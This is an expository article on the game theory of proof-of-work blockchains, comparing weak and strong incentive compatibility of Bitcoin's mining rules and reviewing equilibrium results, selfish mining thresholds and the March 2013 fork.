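# Incentive compatibility of proof-of-work consensus rules: weak and strong definitions and how to test them

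## How proof-of-work mining works as a game

A proof-of-work blockchain is a public record of payments that no bank, company or government keeps. Bitcoin, which started in January 2009, is the best-known example. Miners, now mostly companies, add entries to the record by using computing power to solve a puzzle, and they earn coins for the entries that stay in it. No authority makes them follow the rules, so the rules need to be incentive compatible, meaning that following them is in each miner's own interest, at least when the other miners follow them too.

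Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether Bitcoin's rules are incentive compatible, partly because they define the term differently. The rules are weakly incentive compatible if universal compliance (every miner following the default rules) is an equilibrium, and strongly incentive compatible if it is the only one. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about the game that miners play.

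### Blocks, forks and rewards

A digital coin is easy to copy, so a payee needs to know that the payer has not already spent it. Nakamoto's pseudonymous 2008 white paper, *Bitcoin*, proposed publishing every transaction and having all participants agree on a single order. Miners collect transactions into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the block before it, which is a number computed from that block's data that changes unpredictably if the data changes. A block therefore fixes its whole chain of predecessors, back to the genesis block, which is the first.

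To make a valid block, a miner has to find a version of it whose hash falls below a target. Miners usually do this by changing an arbitrary number in the block and trying again. In an example from *Block Chain*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer guide, the target is 2²⁵⁵ and hashes run up to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, so half of all tries succeed on average. The real target is far lower. Past failures don't bring a miner any closer to success, so a miner with 10% of the computing power has a 10% chance of finding the next block. In *SoK*, a 2015 survey of Bitcoin research, Bonneau, Miller and colleagues note that if the puzzle took a fixed amount of work instead of a random amount, the most powerful miner would win every race.

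Each block has one parent, but two blocks can have the same parent, so the record is a tree. Forks happen by accident when two miners find blocks within seconds of each other. In 2013 this happened about once every 60 blocks (Eyal and Sirer, 2013, *Majority is not Enough*). The branches may contain conflicting payments, so participants need a way to agree on one branch.

Under Bitcoin's longest-chain rule, miners should extend the longest public chain and publish each new block at once. More precisely, they should extend the chain with the most work behind it, which is nearly always the longest. When two branches are equally long, a miner works on whichever it received first and switches if the other pulls ahead. TokenPost's *Bitcoin Mining Concentration Triggers Rare 2-Block Chain Reorganization* reported that in a March 2026 fork, the mining group Foundry USA produced seven blocks in a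 row, and two valid blocks from its rivals AntPool and ViaBTC were permanently dropped from the chain.

Those two blocks earned nothing because a block's reward exists only on the branch that contains the block. The reward is a payment that the finder writes into the block for itself, made up of newly created coins (3.125 bitcoin per block in late 2026) and the fees on the block's transactions. The finder cannot spend it until about 100 more blocks have followed. A block that ends up outside the accepted chain is called an orphaned block, and its reward is lost. Treating the reward as constant per block is a reasonable approximation for now because fees are small. They added 0.61% to the new coins over the two weeks to 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

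### Difficulty adjustment and mining pools

The network's computing power changes constantly, so the puzzle has to get harder or easier to match. Every 2,016 blocks, the software multiplies the difficulty by the target time for those blocks, two weeks, divided by the time they actually took. A single adjustment can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter.

In a typical adjustment on 27 November 2026, the difficulty rose by 7.61% because the preceding 2,016 blocks had taken 13.0 days, or about 155 blocks a day. The period before that had lasted 15.4 days and ended with a cut of 9.13%. Over the long run, the chain grows by roughly 144 blocks a day, however much computing power miners run. The calculation uses only blocks in the chain, so orphaned blocks do not count towards the 2,016.

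A small miner working alone might wait years to find a block. Most therefore join mining pools, whose members work on the same block and divide the reward according to the work each has done. Members earn about the same on average as they would alone, minus the pool's fee, but their income is far steadier. In most pools, an operator chooses which block to extend and when to publish, so analysts usually treat a pool as one miner with the combined power of its members.

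Some miners are large by that measure. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* attributed about 27% of blocks in early October 2026 to Foundry USA, 21% to AntPool, 16% to F2Pool and 10% to ViaBTC. b10c explains in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* that observers match blocks to pools by the name tags that pools insert and the payment addresses they reuse. A pool could look smaller by leaving out the tags and using fresh addresses.

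### Which rules are choices

Bitcoin's validity rules determine which transactions and blocks count. A payment needs its owner's signature, nobody may spend a coin twice, and a block's hash must be below the target. Separate rules cover which branch a miner should extend and when to publish a block. Every participant's software can detect and reject a block with a forged signature. But a block can pass every validity check even if its finder built on an unusual parent or kept it secret for ten minutes.

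Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013) argued in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* that none of Bitcoin's rules is "self-executing", so even the validity rules depend on incentives, like the other two. Cryptography lets everyone detect a bad signature, but the signature rule has force only if people then ignore the transaction. The rule about extending the longest branch is likewise "only words on paper" unless miners have a reason to obey it. Bonneau and colleagues similarly argue that, to a miner, a valid block is whatever the miner believes most other miners will accept and build on.

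Validity is also a matter of choice, so a complete model would include it, but the standard mining game does not. Kroll and colleagues separate agreement about the rules, which they regard as a social process, from agreement about the state, meaning the history of who paid whom. The standard game takes the rules as settled and covers only agreement about the state. A proof that compliance is an equilibrium of this game therefore doesn't establish whether miners would, for example, accept a block that paid its finder double.

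### The standard mining game

Eyal and Sirer introduced most of the model that later work uses, and *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) probably states it most plainly. The model has a fixed set of miners. Miner *i* has mining power α_i, its share of all the computing power, and the shares sum to 1. At the start, only the genesis block exists.

The game proceeds in steps, and exactly one miner finds a block in each step. A step represents about ten minutes on average, though the model doesn't track real time. Miner *i* finds the block with probability α_i, independently of earlier steps. The finder chooses the new block's parent, which can be any public block or any block of its own that it has kept secret. Every miner then decides which of its secret blocks to publish, if any. Each miner sees only the public blocks and its own secret ones.

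The payoff is the miner's long-run share of the longest public chain:

u_i = limit, as *t* grows, of (miner *i*'s blocks in the longest chain at step *t*) ÷ (all blocks in that chain)

This model holds mining power fixed, so it leaves out the decision to buy machines. Kroll and colleagues treat that decision separately and find that total spending on mining should rise until it equals the total reward. The model also leaves out fees, the price of bitcoin, and network delay, since a published block reaches everyone before the next step.

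Delay is the easiest of these to add back to the model. *Mean Field Analysis of Blockchain Systems* (Georghiades, Tanaka and Vishwanath, 2026) lets each miner see only the part of the tree that has reached it, and calculates what fraction of blocks ends up in the longest chain. It also proves that extending the longest chain is an equilibrium in its model. But the model assumes that each miner is too small to affect the chain and publishes every block immediately, which rules out a pool with 27% of the power and any strategy that relies on keeping blocks secret.

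### Why the payoff is a share

Miners pay their electricity bills with coins, but the game scores them on their share of the blocks in the chain because the difficulty adjustment keeps the chain growing at a roughly constant rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a miner with 30% of the mining power deviates in a way that orphans 20 of every 100 blocks, 3 of its own and 17 belonging to others. It gets 27 blocks into the chain instead of the 30 it would get by complying, but its share rises from 30% to 27/80, or 33.75%.

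At first the deviator earns less than it would by following the rules, 38.9 block rewards a day instead of 43.2. Miners still find 144 blocks a day, but only about 115 stay in the chain, so the 2,016-block period stretches to 17.5 days. The difficulty then falls by a fifth. Miners now find 180 blocks a day, of which 144 stay in the chain, and the deviator earns 48.6 block rewards a day. It gave up about 76 block rewards during the first period and needs another 14 days to earn them back, after which it stays ahead as long as it keeps deviating.

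Share is therefore the right measure for a miner that plans to stay in business, but not for one that will leave within a month. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, defend the same payoff differently. They compare the number of blocks to the number of shares in a company, which a stock split can change without making anyone richer, and add that miners are long-lived. The comparison explains why the unit of account is arbitrary, but not why a miner should accept fewer coins per day in exchange for a larger percentage of the blocks. Without the difficulty adjustment, the miner in the example would be permanently worse off.

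### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A strategy in this game is a complete plan. For every history a miner might observe, it specifies which block to build on and which secret blocks to publish. Compliance is one such plan. A best response is a strategy that pays a miner at least as much as any alternative, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each miner, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, with U_i for miner *i*'s expected payoff, σ for the whole set of strategies and σ₋ᵢ for everyone's but *i*'s, the condition is

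U_i(σ) ≥ U_i(σ′_i, σ₋ᵢ) for every miner *i* and every alternative strategy σ′_i.

A simple example shows how the definition works. Three miners each have a third of the mining power. The chain has forked into two branches of equal length, A and B, and each miner must permanently choose one. The branch with two or more miners will outgrow the other in the long run, and blocks on the shorter branch earn nothing.

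| Branches chosen | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Yes: a miner who moves alone to B gets 0 |
| A, A, B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | No: the third miner gets 1/3 by moving to A |
| B, B, B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Yes: a miner who moves alone to A gets 0 |

It is an equilibrium for all three miners to mine on A, and also for all three to mine on B. In an equilibrium, no miner can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This definition does not rule out gains from two miners switching together, and it gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another.

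### What compliance pays, and what happens in a tie

Suppose every miner in the full game complies. One block appears per step, its finder publishes it immediately, and the next finder builds on it. No two blocks compete, so none is orphaned, and after *t* steps the chain contains all *t* blocks found since the genesis block. Miner *i* finds each block independently with probability α_i, so its share of the chain converges to α_i by the law of large numbers. A pool with 27% of the power gets 27% of the blocks, or about 39 a day.

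Universal compliance is an equilibrium exactly when no miner i can earn more than α_i against compliant opponents. It has been known since the white paper that this condition fails if one miner has more than half the power. That miner can ignore everyone else's blocks and build only on its own. Its branch eventually becomes and remains the longest, so its payoff is 1. Most papers therefore assume that every α_i is below one half and examine whether a smaller miner can also earn more than α_i.

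For a smaller miner the answer can depend on ties. Under universal compliance ties never arise in this game, but a deviator can create one by holding a block back and releasing it when someone else publishes a block at the same height. Selfish mining, the best-known deviation, does this. The other miners then have two equally long branches to choose from. Eyal and Sirer write γ for the tie-breaking share, the fraction of the other miners' power that works on the deviator's block. The deviator works on its own block too, so the next block lands on its branch with probability

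α + γ(1 − α).

With α = 0.3, that is 30% if γ = 0, 65% if γ = 1/2, and certainty if γ = 1.

Under Bitcoin's rule of working on the first block received, γ depends on how quickly the deviator's block travels compared with the rival block, and so on how well connected the deviator is. Theorists therefore have to assume a value. Bahrani and Weinberg describe deviations for both extremes, where the deviator wins every tie or loses every tie. Mueller-Frank and colleagues assume that compliant miners choose between tied branches at random, so γ is 1/2 on average.

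## What weak and strong incentive compatibility mean

If no miner can earn more than α_i against compliant opponents, universal compliance is an equilibrium. The distinction between weak and strong incentive compatibility concerns whether miners might still settle into some other equilibrium. This distinction dates to the 2015 survey by Bonneau and colleagues, who noted that nobody had formally defined incentive compatibility for Bitcoin. They suspected that the term was popular because of its "intuitive appeal and marketing value".

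### The definitions in full

Bonneau and colleagues gave the two definitions only in words, under the names weak and strong stability. They wrote that if universal compliance is not an equilibrium, one has to ask whether the equilibrium miners reach instead still keeps the chain working.

C denotes the profile in which every miner complies, and (s_i, C₋ᵢ) denotes the profile in which only miner *i* switches to strategy s_i.

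- The rules are strongly incentive compatible if U_i(C) ≥ U_i(s_i, C₋ᵢ) for every miner *i* and every strategy s_i, and if for every other profile σ there is some miner *i* and some strategy s_i with U_i(s_i, σ₋ᵢ) > U_i(σ).
- They are weakly incentive compatible if the same inequality holds at C, but at least one other profile σ also leaves no miner with a profitable switch.
- They are not incentive compatible if there is some miner *i* and some strategy s_i with U_i(s_i, C₋ᵢ) > U_i(C).

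Finding one miner who can earn more by deviating when everyone else complies is enough to show that rules are not incentive compatible. Proving the weak version, that universal compliance is an equilibrium, requires ruling out every such deviation. Proving the strong version is harder because it also requires showing that, in every other strategy profile, some miner could gain by switching strategies.

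A miner who is sure that the others will comply has as much reason to comply under the weak version as under the strong one. The difference matters to a miner who is unsure whether the others will comply, because under the weak version an arrangement in which some miners don't comply would also be stable.

Rules that are not incentive compatible can still produce a usable record. Bonneau and colleagues list five properties of a stable chain: participants eventually agree on all but the newest blocks, the probability of a fork *n* blocks deep shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ, new transactions keep getting in, the chain contains only valid transactions, and a miner with power α finds about a fraction α of the blocks. If a majority of the mining power complies and messages travel quickly, the first four hold whatever the remaining miners do. A pool that withholds blocks then takes income from other miners,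 but payments still go through. This result assumes a compliant majority, but if withholding pays for one miner it may pay for several, and in 2015 nobody knew what equilibria exist when miners can withhold.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness* (2024) studies a proof-of-stake blockchain, where participants called validators put up coins instead of computing power. Universal obedience is not an equilibrium there, because a validator can gain by deviating. But in every equilibrium, some validator eventually proposes a block as the protocol prescribes, and all later validators then follow the protocol too. The paper calls this eventual incentive compatibility. These rules are not incentive compatible by the definitions above, but they lead to universal obedience in the long run in every equilibrium, which weak incentive compatibility does not guarantee.

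### Three miners and two rules

Now the same three equal miners face a forked chain whose two branches follow different rules, L and M. The miners on the winning branch still split a reward of 1. The table shows one miner's payoff from each choice, first in this game and then in a variant where users reject every M block.

| The other two choose | L pays | M pays | L pays if users reject M | M pays if users reject M |
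|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and L | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| L and M | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| M and M | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

When users accept either rule, the miners are in equilibrium if all three choose L or all three choose M, as with branches A and B earlier. They are also in equilibrium if each flips a fair coin. Each then expects 1/3 from either choice, but three times in four the miners split two against one and the miner in the minority gets nothing. Rule L is only weakly incentive compatible because there are equilibria other than all three miners choosing L.

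When users reject M blocks, L pays more in every row. The only equilibrium is then all three miners choosing L, so L is strongly incentive compatible. The miners and their power are the same as before, so this result depends entirely on the users.

But the variant treats the users' behaviour as fixed. If users also prefer whichever rule most others accept, they face the same coordination problem as the miners, and M could become self-sustaining again. Similarly, Kroll and colleagues write in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* that Bitcoin needs agreement on the rules, on the history of payments, and that the currency has value, and that if any one of these fails, the others will unravel.

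Bonneau and colleagues describe a conflict between two Bitcoin rules in March 2013. An update removed a bug that had limited the size of blocks, and older software rejected the larger blocks that followed. Participants running the update abandoned a branch of 24 blocks and stopped making larger blocks for two months to give others time to upgrade. The new rule then took over and excluded anyone who had not upgraded. Each rule worked while enough participants followed it, which fits the version of the game with more than one equilibrium.

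### A profitable deviation is not dominance

Bonneau and colleagues write that withholding blocks "dominates compliance" for a miner with more than a third of the power, because it earns a larger share against compliant miners. In game theory, dominance is a stronger claim. Strategy *s* strictly dominates compliance, *c*, for miner *i* if

U_i(s, σ₋ᵢ) > U_i(c, σ₋ᵢ) for every σ₋ᵢ,

that is, whatever the other miners do. Weak dominance requires only that *s* never pays less and sometimes pays more.

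The result on withholding compares the two strategies only against compliant opponents. Suppose the others instead use inertial mining, staying on their current branch unless a rival branch is several blocks longer. A compliant miner still gets α_i, and Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more if every miner has less than half the power and the required lead is large enough. Withholding therefore does not strictly dominate compliance.

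If compliance were strictly dominated, it would not be part of any equilibrium, because a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response. A profitable deviation shows only that universal compliance is not an equilibrium, and some miners might still comply in whatever equilibrium replaces it.

A convenient test for strong incentive compatibility is whether compliance strictly dominates every alternative for every miner, as L does when users reject M blocks. If it does, universal compliance must be the sole equilibrium. But universal compliance can be the sole equilibrium even when compliance is not dominant for every miner. Suppose one miner has 60% of the mining power and a private reason to choose L no matter what, while two small miners only want to be on the winning branch. Everyone choosing L is the sole equilibrium, but L is not dominant for the small miners because they would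 choose M if the large one did.

*A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) uses dominance differently. It defines a protocol as incentive compatible if following it is a Nash equilibrium after weakly dominated strategies are removed. This step can remove implausible equilibria. Suppose three miners vote on the rule, and each earns 1/3 if L wins and 1/4 if M wins, regardless of its own vote. Three votes for M are an equilibrium, because no single vote changes the result. But a miner never earns less by voting for L, and it earns more when the other two votes are split, so voting for M is weakly dominated and only L remains. In the fork game, this step removes nothing, because M is the better choice for a miner when the other two pick it.

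### Reaching an equilibrium and returning to it

Miners may never reach an equilibrium, even when it is the only one. In the invented game below, two miners can each comply (C) or deviate in one of two ways (X or Y). Each cell lists the row miner's payoff first.

| | C | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| X | 0, 6 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Y | 0, 6 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

Both miners complying is the only equilibrium, even if they may randomise. But if both start at X and take turns switching to a best response, neither ever complies, because against X or Y one of the deviations yields 10 and compliance yields only 6. The column miner moves to Y and the row miner follows, then the column miner moves back to X, the row miner follows, and the cycle repeats.

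*Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) defines a criterion based on sequences of steps in which participants improve their own payoffs. The analyst specifies which misbehaviour matters, such as abstaining or producing conflicting blocks, then checks whether these steps would lead to it. The criterion is weaker than Nash equilibrium because a protocol can meet it even if other, harmless deviations are profitable.

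Recovering an equilibrium is separate from reaching it in the first place. *PREStO* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras, 2019), a framework for comparing blockchain protocols, uses "stability" for whether the protocol is an equilibrium and "persistence" for whether it recovers after something forces it out of equilibrium. A property is strongly persistent if, from any starting state, it eventually holds for good, and weakly persistent if it always returns eventually. Universal compliance in the table is not even weakly persistent when the miners take turns in this way, because it never occurs if both start at X.

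A study of nurseries suggests that restoring the original incentives may not restore people's original behaviour. Gneezy and Rustichini studied fines for parents who collected their children late, as Azouvi and Hicks (2019) recount in *Tools for Game Theoretic Models of Security for Cryptocurrencies*. Parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later. When the fine ended, they did not go back to their old behaviour.

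Designers can sometimes come much closer to a robust equilibrium. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) distinguishes locally from globally stable equilibria in a model with rational, altruistic and malicious participants. It examines blockchains where a quorum must approve each block, which tempts participants to free-ride by skipping the checks. In the commonly used versions, free-riding is a globally stable equilibrium, and following the protocol is almost never an equilibrium. Either of two amendments makes following the protocol globally stable and stops free-riding from being an equilibrium.

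### Unique strategies or unique outcomes

Strong incentive compatibility, read literally, is impossible in the standard mining game because a strategy is a complete plan, covering even situations that never arise. A miner could add one rule to the compliant plan: after keeping any block secret for a hundred steps, keep the next one secret too. A miner with this plan never keeps a first block secret, so the rule never takes effect, whatever the other miners do. If universal compliance is an equilibrium, then it is also an equilibrium for one miner to use this plan while the others use the original compliant plan.

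Inertial mining is a less artificial example. On path, it produces the same behaviour as the longest-chain rule, since every miner publishes immediately and extends the only chain. The two strategies differ off path, when someone has created a fork. Inertial mining is an equilibrium for any large enough required lead, so each such lead gives a separate equilibrium with the same blockchain.

It therefore seems better to require unique outcomes, meaning that every equilibrium produces a single chain in which each miner's share is α_i. "Outcome" has to cover more than payoffs, because in the fork game every miner gets 1/3 whether all choose L or all choose M, but users end up with different rules.

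Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants, has a similar distinction. A social choice function *f* gives the desired outcome f(θ) for each possible set of circumstances θ, such as the participants' preferences. Rules partially implement *f* if, for every θ, at least one equilibrium produces f(θ). They fully implement *f* if, for every θ, an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium produces f(θ).

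Partial implementation can be very easy. If at least three participants all know θ, a mechanism can collect a report of θ from each and act on any report that all of them, or all but one, make. No participant can change the result by deviating alone from a unanimous report, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth, but also for everyone to tell the same lie. Full implementation is much more demanding. It requires *f* to satisfy a condition that the economist Eric Maskin identified in 1977, now called Maskin monotonicity.

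For mining, θ can be the distribution of power among miners, and f(θ) a single chain in which each miner's share is proportional to its power. Weak incentive compatibility at every θ is sufficient but not necessary for partial implementation. For example, when every miner has less than half the power, inertial mining partially implements Nakamoto's intended outcome even where the longest-chain rule is not an equilibrium.

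Full implementation corresponds to strong incentive compatibility, but applies to outcomes instead of strategies, and it is impossible in the standard game. Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that whenever one miner is larger than each of the others, the game has an equilibrium in which that miner ends up with the whole chain. No choice of default strategy removes this equilibrium, because it depends only on the game's moves and payoffs. They consider the equilibrium unrealistic, since the other miners would have no reason to stay and bitcoin would probably lose its value, but a model can rule it out only if it includes those reactions.

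### Other meanings of "weak" and "strong"

"Weak" and "strong" are also used for several other distinctions, including the one between an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where a deviator gains nothing, and a strict one, where it loses something. Strategies that differ only in situations that never arise in equilibrium give a miner the same payoff, so no equilibrium of the standard game is strict in the literal sense. Claims of strictness make sense only for deviations that change what a miner actually does.

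A "strong Nash equilibrium" is one from which no group of players can gain by switching together. In the fork game, all three miners choosing L is not a strong Nash equilibrium unless users reject M blocks, because two of the miners could otherwise move to M and get 1/2 each instead of 1/3.

A strong Nash equilibrium need not be the only equilibrium. *Better Incentives for Proof-of-Work* (Sliwinski and Wattenhofer, 2022) illustrates this with a design in which each new block refers to all earlier blocks that no other block has yet referred to, so the chain discards none of them. A block earns an amount *b*, minus a penalty *c* for every block it competes with. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 1, a group with four of ten blocks earns 40 out of 100. If the group makes one of its blocks compete with someone else's, both blocks lose 1 and the group earns 39 out of 98, or 39.8%, so both its income and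 its share fall.

Sliwinski and Wattenhofer conclude that universal compliance is a "strict, strong Nash equilibrium", meaning that every miner and every minority coalition strictly prefers to comply. They also note other equilibria, in which one miner threatens to hurt the others at its own expense. The design is therefore only weakly incentive compatible, as Bonneau and colleagues define the term.

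Leonardos and colleagues also mention a distinction between strong and weak incentive compatibility, which depends on whether a single entity controls the majority. They cite *Why Buy When You Can Rent?*, a 2016 paper by Bonneau on bribing miners, but it defines neither term, and Bonneau remarks that incentive compatibility has no agreed definition. The paper's closest match is a contrast between a single majority miner, who would protect its future income by not attacking the currency, and many small miners, each of whom gains by accepting a bribe. Leonardos and colleagues probably introduced the labels themselves.

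"Incentive compatible" has several meanings even without "weak" or "strong" in front of it. In mechanism design it usually means that participants do best by revealing their true preferences. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (2020) distinguishes a dominant-strategy version, in which following the protocol is best whatever others do, from a Bayesian-Nash version, in which following it is best if the others do too. It adds that writers on cryptocurrency sometimes use the term to mean just Nash equilibrium. Azouvi and Hicks describe another usage, in which a protocol is incentive compatible if people gain by taking part instead of "staying at home". This condition doesn't imply the weak version, because a miner could gain by taking part but gain more by breaking the rules.

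### Every verdict depends on the game

All of these definitions refer to every miner and every available strategy, so whether a set of rules is incentive compatible can depend on the strategies in the model, the payoff and the distribution of power. Suppose a pool has 27% of the power, about the share of Foundry USA in October 2026, and every other miner is smaller. In the model of Kroll and colleagues, where miners see every block immediately and cannot withhold any, universal compliance is an equilibrium but not the only one. In a 2016 model by Kiayias and colleagues, cited by Mueller-Frank and colleagues, miners also see every block immediately and each can build at most one block at each height. Universal compliance is then an equilibrium as long as no miner has more than 30.8% of the power. In the standard game with random tie-breaking, selfish mining is profitable for any miner above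 25%, so the same pool makes the rules incentive incompatible.

Incentive compatibility can also depend on the starting state. Leonardos and colleagues require compliance to be a best response from every initial state, including the middle of a fork. But their payoff is a long-run average, so a one-off gain from an existing fork does not count.

Whether a deviation benefits a miner can depend on how the payoff is defined. In the earlier example, where a miner orphans a fifth of all blocks, the deviation lowers the miner's income before the difficulty adjusts but raises its share of the chain.

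## The view that following the rules is one equilibrium among many

On this view, Bitcoin's rules are weakly but not strongly incentive compatible. A miner does best by following the rules if everyone else does, but the same is true of many other conventions, and miners could have settled on one of those instead. Kroll and colleagues made this argument in 2013. Later work supports their claim that there are many equilibria, but finds that following the rules is one of them only if no miner is too large.

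### Monotonic strategies

Kroll and colleagues model mining as a series of rounds. In each round, every miner picks an existing block to build on, and one miner finds a new block. This choice is a miner's only decision, because miners in the model publish every block immediately. A strategy S is a function that takes the tree of blocks L and returns the chosen block, S(L). A miner earns the reward for each of its blocks on the "long-term consensus chain", which consists of the blocks that lie on the longest path with probability one as time goes to infinity.

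A strategy is monotonic if it always moves on to a new block that appears where it was already working. In symbols, if a new block *b* has the parent S(L), and L′ is the tree L with *b* added, then

S(L′) = *b*.

The longest-chain rule is monotonic, because the longest chain is still the longest after it gains a block.

The theorem is that, for any monotonic strategy S, it is a Nash equilibrium for every miner to use S. Suppose all miners but one use S. If the last miner uses it too, each new block becomes the parent of the next, so a single branch grows forever and contains every block that this miner finds, and the miner collects a reward for each one. Switching to another strategy would not help the miner find blocks faster, since the chance of solving the puzzle doesn't depend on which block it builds on. It could only put some of the miner's blocks off the growing branch, where they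 would earn nothing, so the miner cannot gain by switching.

This proof uses nothing specific to the longest chain, and there are infinitely many other monotonic strategies. For example, a miner could start at the genesis block and follow the tree forward. At each fork, it would take the *k*-th branch to appear, or the latest branch if there are fewer than *k*, and then build on the block where it ends up. Each value of *k* gives a different monotonic strategy. With *k* = 1, miners stay on the oldest branch however long the others become.

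If the game starts from the genesis block alone and everyone uses the same monotonic strategy, the result is always a single chain containing every block. The strategies differ only once a fork exists. So this infinite family does not violate strong incentive compatibility if the definition requires a unique outcome, not a unique strategy. The family still matters because network delays and software faults cause real chains to fork, and miners with different conventions would then keep different histories.

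### Why the longest chain

If every monotonic strategy would work equally well, it is not obvious why miners all use the same one. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the longest-chain rule is a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The rule came with Bitcoin's reference software, so the first miners used it, and each newcomer then did best by copying the majority.

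A focal point can change. Kroll and colleagues point out that a group with most of the mining power could announce a different strategy and expect the rest to follow, because any miner who kept to the old one would risk having their blocks ignored.

They also compare mining to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, though both hunters prefer the stag. Kroll and colleagues think that miners stuck in a bad equilibrium would restore the good one, if necessary by changing the protocol. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about behavior outside the game, since the mining game has no move for changing the protocol.

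### The fork of March 2013

The software conflict of March 2013, described earlier, forced miners to choose between conventions. The branch built by the updated software, version 0.8, was longer than the one built by version 0.7 and had most of the computing power, so under the longest-chain rule miners should have kept extending it. They agreed to abandon it anyway. Some went back to version 0.7, its branch overtook the other, and everyone returned to the usual rule. Kroll and colleagues describe this as the mining community deciding by consensus to make an exception.

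The decision took most of a night, according to the timeline in *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019). The branches split at about 22:00 UTC on 11 March, and participants began discussing the split about an hour and a half later. At 01:30 a forum post asked miners to stop working on the 0.8 branch. The 0.7 branch caught up at about 06:20, and by 07:30 nobody was mining the 0.8 branch. Bitcoin's price fell from about $48 at 01:00 to about $36 at 03:00. Each abandoned block cost its finder a reward of 25 bitcoins.

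The participants did not find the choice obvious. The developer Gavin Andresen noted in the chat that the 0.8 branch was longer and wrote "first rule of bitcoin: majority hashpower wins". The operator of BTC Guild, a pool with about a quarter of the mining power, offered to "single handedly" return the majority to 0.7, but first wanted confirmation that this was the right thing to do. Another developer agreed that it was, but said they should have consensus first.

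The shorter branch's one advantage was that both versions accepted its blocks. Once it was ahead, every miner's software would follow it. Participants running 0.7 would have kept rejecting the 0.8 branch however long it grew.

BTC Guild gave up its own rewards on the 0.8 branch by switching to the 0.7 branch. Biais and colleagues quote a comment by Narayanan that this need not have been a sacrifice for the good of the network. If the operator expected the 0.7 branch to win anyway, switching early minimized its losses, since any further blocks it mined on the 0.8 branch would also have been wasted.

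The episode is good evidence that miners follow whatever they expect other miners to follow, even when that means breaking the default rule. But the theorem's proof assumes that a single miner cannot change which branch wins, and BTC Guild apparently could.

### When a deviator can change which branch wins

The assumption is false in general under the longest-chain rule, because compliant miners abandon their own blocks and move to a deviator's fork if it becomes the longest. The assumption is much safer for a convention such as staying on the oldest branch, where nobody follows a later fork however long it gets.

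The theorem still holds for the longest-chain rule because Kroll and colleagues define a miner's payoff as its total reward. A compliant miner already gets all its blocks into the chain, so orphaning other miners' blocks doesn't increase that total. The result does not carry over to the standard game, where the payoff is the miner's share of blocks in the chain, which orphaning other miners' blocks can increase.

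In *Blockchain Mining Games*, Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2016) use the share as the payoff and allow a deviator's fork to win. They call the earlier analysis "quite restricted". In the first of their two games, miners still publish every block immediately and choose only which block to build on.

All the compliant miners behave alike, so they count as a single opponent with a share 1 − α of the mining power, where α is the deviator's share. The state of the game is a pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* is the number of blocks the deviator has built since the last block both sides accept, and *b* is the number the others have built. The others give up their branch as soon as the deviator's is one block longer, but stay on their own in a tie, so γ is 0. The deviator decides when to give up its own branch.

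Complying means giving up at (0, 1), that is, accepting a rival's block as soon as it appears. If the deviator fights on and never gives up, its probability of eventually getting ahead is

(α / (1 − α))^(1 + *b* − *a*).

From (0, 1), the attempt has about an 18% chance of success for a miner with 30% of the mining power and 52% for a miner with 42%. The deviator loses any blocks it has built on its branch if the attempt fails, and the other miners lose theirs if it succeeds.

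To weigh these against each other, Kiayias and colleagues write the deviator's best expected gain over the next *k* levels of the chain as

*k* · g* + φ(*a*, *b*),

where g* is its long-run gain per level and φ(*a*, *b*) is the value of the head start it has in state (*a*, *b*). They show that compliance is a best response exactly when φ(0, 1) = φ(0, 0), so that fighting a rival's new block is worth no more than accepting it. They then prove two facts about small miners. If it pays to fight from one block behind, it also pays to fight from two behind. And it cannot pay to fight from two behind if 2α² < (1 − α)³, which holds up to about α = 0.361. Universal compliance is therefore an equilibrium of this game if no miner has more than 36.1% of the power.

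For larger miners, they construct a deviation that pays. The deviator ignores a rival's new block and tries to build beside it. If the rivals find another block before it finds any, it accepts the older of their two blocks and fights the newer one. Once it has a block of its own on the branch, it keeps going until it is one ahead or the rivals' branch reaches three blocks. When it gives up, it accepts all but the newest of the rivals' blocks and tries again. Its long-run share of the chain is

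α²(2 + 2α − 5α² + 2α³) / (1 − α² + 2α³ − α⁴).

A miner with 40% of the power would get only 36.1% of the blocks this way. With 45.5% it would roughly break even, and with 48% it would get 49.9%. No pool was near the break-even share in October 2026, but Foundry USA and AntPool had about 48% between them, so a merger would have put them above it.

The exact threshold lies between 36.1% and 45.5%. Kiayias and colleagues computed it numerically by finding the best deviation when the deviator has to give up once the rivals' branch reaches a given length:

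| Rivals' branch length at which the deviator must give up | Power above which deviating pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 45.4% |
| 5 | 43.2% |
| 10 | 42.2% |
| No limit | 41.8% |

The deviator gains most of its advantage from short races. Letting it continue a race beyond ten blocks lowers the threshold by less than half a percentage point.

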